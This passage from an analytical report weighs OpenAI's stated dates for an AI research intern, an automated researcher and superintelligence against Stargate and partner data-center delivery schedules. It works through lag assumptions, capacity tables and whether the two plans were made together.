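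Capacity in August 2027 will most likely be close to Epoch AI's figure, perhaps without Lordstown. As a rough check, FutureSearch forecasts about 1.9 GW of facility power at the end of 2027, excluding foreign sites, while Epoch AI's dates give about 2.1 GW. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because FutureSearch drew on Epoch AI's work.

### If the researcher mainly needs chips to run on

The seven-month lag is based on the assumption that the new chips will train a model, but the AI researcher could plausibly need them mostly to run. On the October 2025 livestream, Pachocki pointed to "in-context compute", the computing a model does while it reasons through a problem, as a basis for the roadmap, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. His later description of a research lab in a data center also supports this.

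With no lag, the cutoff moves from August 2027 to March 2028. By Epoch AI's dates, this adds four Shackelford buildings (560 MW), for a total of 1,738 MW. Compute at the two Texas campuses nearly doubles, from 1.3 to 2.6 million H100e. The conclusion stays the same, because the four big campuses are still nine months away at that point.

This result changes only if every site is on time. Half the capacity would then be running on December 31, 2027, exactly three months before the target, so the researcher would barely have its compute in time. The same is true for any lag of six months or less, including the three months estimated for more reinforcement learning on an existing model.

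The no-lag view applies only to running the AI researcher, because OpenAI must first train it on chips that were working some months earlier. The right cutoff is March 2028 for chips that run copies of it, and August 2027 (or December, if no new base model is needed) for chips that train it. One copy finishing one long project would meet the October 2025 goal, and running that copy might take very few chips.

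Running copies is where the late campuses could matter most, because Stargate's capacity would quadruple between March and the end of December 2028.

### Superintelligence

If "a few thousand days" in Altman's essay means 2,000 to 4,000 days, the target falls between March 2030 and September 2035. Subtracting seven months gives cutoffs of August 2029 for 2,000 days, May 2032 for 3,000 and February 2035 for 4,000. On Epoch AI's dates, all seven campuses would be complete by August 2029, so the longer contracts are a better test.

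| Capacity | Running by August 2029 | Running by May 2032 | Running by February 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom's 10 GW, due by the end of 2029 | About 8.6 GW | All | All |
| OpenAI's 30 GW goal for 2030 | About 14 GW | All | All |
| Ohio's 8 GW, due by 2032 | About 1.9 GW | About 6.9 GW | All |

These figures assume even deliveries within each year, steady growth toward 30 GW, and Broadcom's 5 GW arriving in 2028 as its chief executive expects. The rows overlap, so they can't be added.

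Day 2,000 is the only one of the three dates that comes before the 30 GW goal is due. OpenAI would pass 15 GW, half of its goal, in late September 2029. Adding seven months gives late April 2030, six weeks after day 2,000, so by this measure superintelligence and its compute would arrive at about the same time. If the 30 GW arrived a year late, day 2,000 would come first by about thirteen months.

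On day 3,000, the whole 30 GW would have been running for almost two years, or almost one if it arrived a year late. Day 4,000 is later than the end of every contract in the table. Neither comparison means much, because OpenAI will presumably have signed more contracts by then. In the summer of 2026 alone, its Ohio and Georgia projects extended its delivery schedule from 2030 to 2032. Any target in the mid-2030s will seem to come after its compute if it is compared only with today's contracts.

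The result for Altman's New Delhi estimate, which puts early superintelligence around February 2028, is similar to that for the researcher target. With a seven-month lag, the cutoff is July 2027, when Epoch AI's dates give 1,038 MW, or 15%.

### Which verdicts change

The table uses the seven campuses for every target. "Before" means that the target comes before its compute.

| Target | Lag | Every site on time | As Epoch AI projects | A further year late |
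|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern, September 2026 | Seven months or none | Before | Before | Before |
| Early superintelligence, February 2028 | Seven months | Before | Before | Before |
| Early superintelligence, February 2028 | None | With | Before | Before |
| Researcher, March 2028 | Seven months | Before | Before | Before |
| Researcher, March 2028 | None | With | Before | Before |
| Superintelligence, day 2,000 | Seven months | After | After | Before |
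| Superintelligence, day 2,000 | None | After | After | With |
| Superintelligence, days 3,000 and 4,000 | Seven months or none | After | After | After |

The conclusion about the researcher target changes only under the least likely assumption. The conclusion about the Day 2,000 target could change more easily, since one more year of delay is quite possible and would reverse it.

### Whether an early target can do without the late compute

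Both research targets come before most of the planned capacity, and it is tempting to conclude that neither depends on it. That inference has three premises:

1. Most of the capacity will start running after the target date.
2. OpenAI knew this when it set the date.
3. Chips that aren't running yet can't help.

The first is sound for the intern. For the researcher it holds unless the sites are on time.

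The second is doubtful. When OpenAI announced the researcher date in October 2025, its partners were promising much earlier deliveries than Epoch AI now projects. Abilene was due by mid-2026, and Milam and Lordstown by March 2027, which would have put about 1.9 GW in place five months before the researcher's cutoff. If Bisnow's 2026 date had applied to the whole New Mexico campus, the total would have been 3.6 GW, just over half. A campus that size could hardly have opened so soon after the builders cleared the land, but OpenAI may have expected part of it. So the company could have chosen March 2028 expecting that compute, in which case the delays since then threaten the target.

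The third premise is nearly right. A campus can help research a little before it opens, because a company that expects new chips for its customers soon can leave more of its current chips with researchers. Conversely, if OpenAI concluded that its 2027 capacity would be late, it might move chips from research to customers well before the shortfall began.

The intern goal is one test of the inference, and the result supports it. Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene opened at least two months late, but OpenAI still declared the goal met more than three weeks early. The case is weaker because OpenAI's total capacity was probably growing nearly threefold that year, mostly through other cloud providers, and because the goal had no pass mark, which made it easier to meet with less compute.

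If OpenAI has an automated researcher in March 2028, it will almost certainly have trained the system without the four campuses due at the end of that year. That doesn't mean the chips OpenAI had in 2026 would have been enough.

### Whether later capacity means later gains

Most of OpenAI's planned capacity arrives after 2027. On the steady path to 30 GW, about two thirds of the total arrives after 2028. This schedule could reflect a bet that the biggest advances will come around 2030, but only if OpenAI chose the late dates, wants the late capacity mainly for research, and is risking its own money on it.

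OpenAI had little choice about the delivery dates, because a large campus takes two years or more to build. A lease signed in August 2026 can't deliver much before the second half of 2028. The signing dates are a better guide to what the company wanted. It signed for 10 GW three years before its own deadline, which suggests it wants its compute as soon as possible.

Growth alone would also put most of the capacity at the end. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Anything that grows at that rate adds 70% of its final total in the last year. OpenAI's steady path adds 42% in 2030, or perhaps 57% in terms of compute, because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI's plan is, if anything, less weighted toward the end than it would be if the company only kept pace with the industry.

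The second condition is no better supported. OpenAI (2026) cited both frontier training and product demand as reasons for securing capacity when it announced the Ohio lease. Demand alone could explain the growth in capacity. Stan reports that OpenAI projects a nearly tenfold rise in revenue, from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, while capacity would rise about fivefold over the same years. OpenAI's early 2026 forecast also had spending on research compute leveling off after 2028, the opposite of what the inference implies.

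Partners are financing much of the construction, so OpenAI's planned spending could rise while its projected cash burn fell. Deutscher reports that Nvidia has agreed to cover SB Energy's losses in Ohio if OpenAI gives up its 20-year lease and no other tenant appears. The lease is therefore weaker evidence of OpenAI's beliefs than it would be if OpenAI carried the whole risk.

OpenAI's commitment to capacity in 2032 shows only that it expects compute to stay valuable, which would be true if today's models found more customers. This limits the best remaining argument for the inference, the fair point that a company expecting AI progress to stall would not sign for capacity that far ahead.

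### Whether OpenAI planned the two schedules together

OpenAI's leaders were thinking about compute when they set the research targets. They presented the research dates and the build-out in the same livestream, and the intern goal included a chip count. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported a plan for 30 GW at a cost of about $1.4 trillion, and said Altman connected the scale of the build-out to scientific progress.

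OpenAI could consider both schedules without fitting one to the other. If it had planned the sites around the automated researcher, one would expect the largest deliveries to come before August 2027, or at least before March 2028. One would also expect the investment program to end around the target date, and a change to one schedule to lead to a change in the other.

The delivery dates promised in September 2025 were fairly close to the first target, with 1.9 GW due by March 2027. The current dates are not, though that may only mean that a joint plan has slipped.

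The second fails because the researcher is due in March 2028, seven months before the planned Stargate investment period ends. In the same week as the October 2025 livestream, OpenAI announced its Michigan campus and described more than $450 billion of Stargate investment over the next three years, according to Harlow's *OpenAI Plans to Build Data Center Near Ann Arbor*.

The third has also failed so far. Since October 2025 OpenAI has dropped the Abilene expansion, and several campuses have fallen behind schedule. In November 2026 its executives reportedly discussed revising their expectations for 2027. OpenAI hasn't changed the March 2028 date, which it restated in September, before the November discussions. There may be innocent reasons for this, such as cloud contracts that replaced the missing capacity, falling costs, or reluctance to change a public date. But they all imply that the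 target can stay in place despite a year's delay at several campuses, as one would expect if the two plans were only loosely connected.

Stargate and the Oracle, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom deals all came before the livestream, but this order is weak evidence either way because OpenAI may have settled its research dates internally long before it announced them.

The dates fit well with a joint plan in which OpenAI builds the researcher with the chips it has by late 2027 and then runs it on the campuses that open at the end of 2028. Under that plan, the target should come before the campuses open. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed this plan, and product demand would produce the same schedule.

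### Published comparisons

No published analysis appears to have set OpenAI's research targets against its deliveries site by site. Several cover part of the ground.

Epoch AI's estimate of a 2.5 million H100e training run comes closest to this comparison, because it links the growth of data centers to the size of the models they can train. It covers the largest run by any company and includes no lag or target date, so it can't be used to tell whether OpenAI's automated researcher will have the compute in time. The two Texas campuses reach that size in the target month, but with the lag, the resulting model arrives in October 2028.

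By contrast, FutureSearch's forecast of 2.2 GW at the end of 2027 covers delivery in detail but leaves out the targets and most of the capacity OpenAI rents.

The day after the livestream, The Information asked how realistic the 2028 timeline was and tied the goal to OpenAI's focus on coding, a skill that would help models run experiments. The models' abilities could turn out to matter more than the compute schedule. If the automated researcher is late, it may be because the models lack a skill that an extra campus in 2027 would not necessarily have given them.
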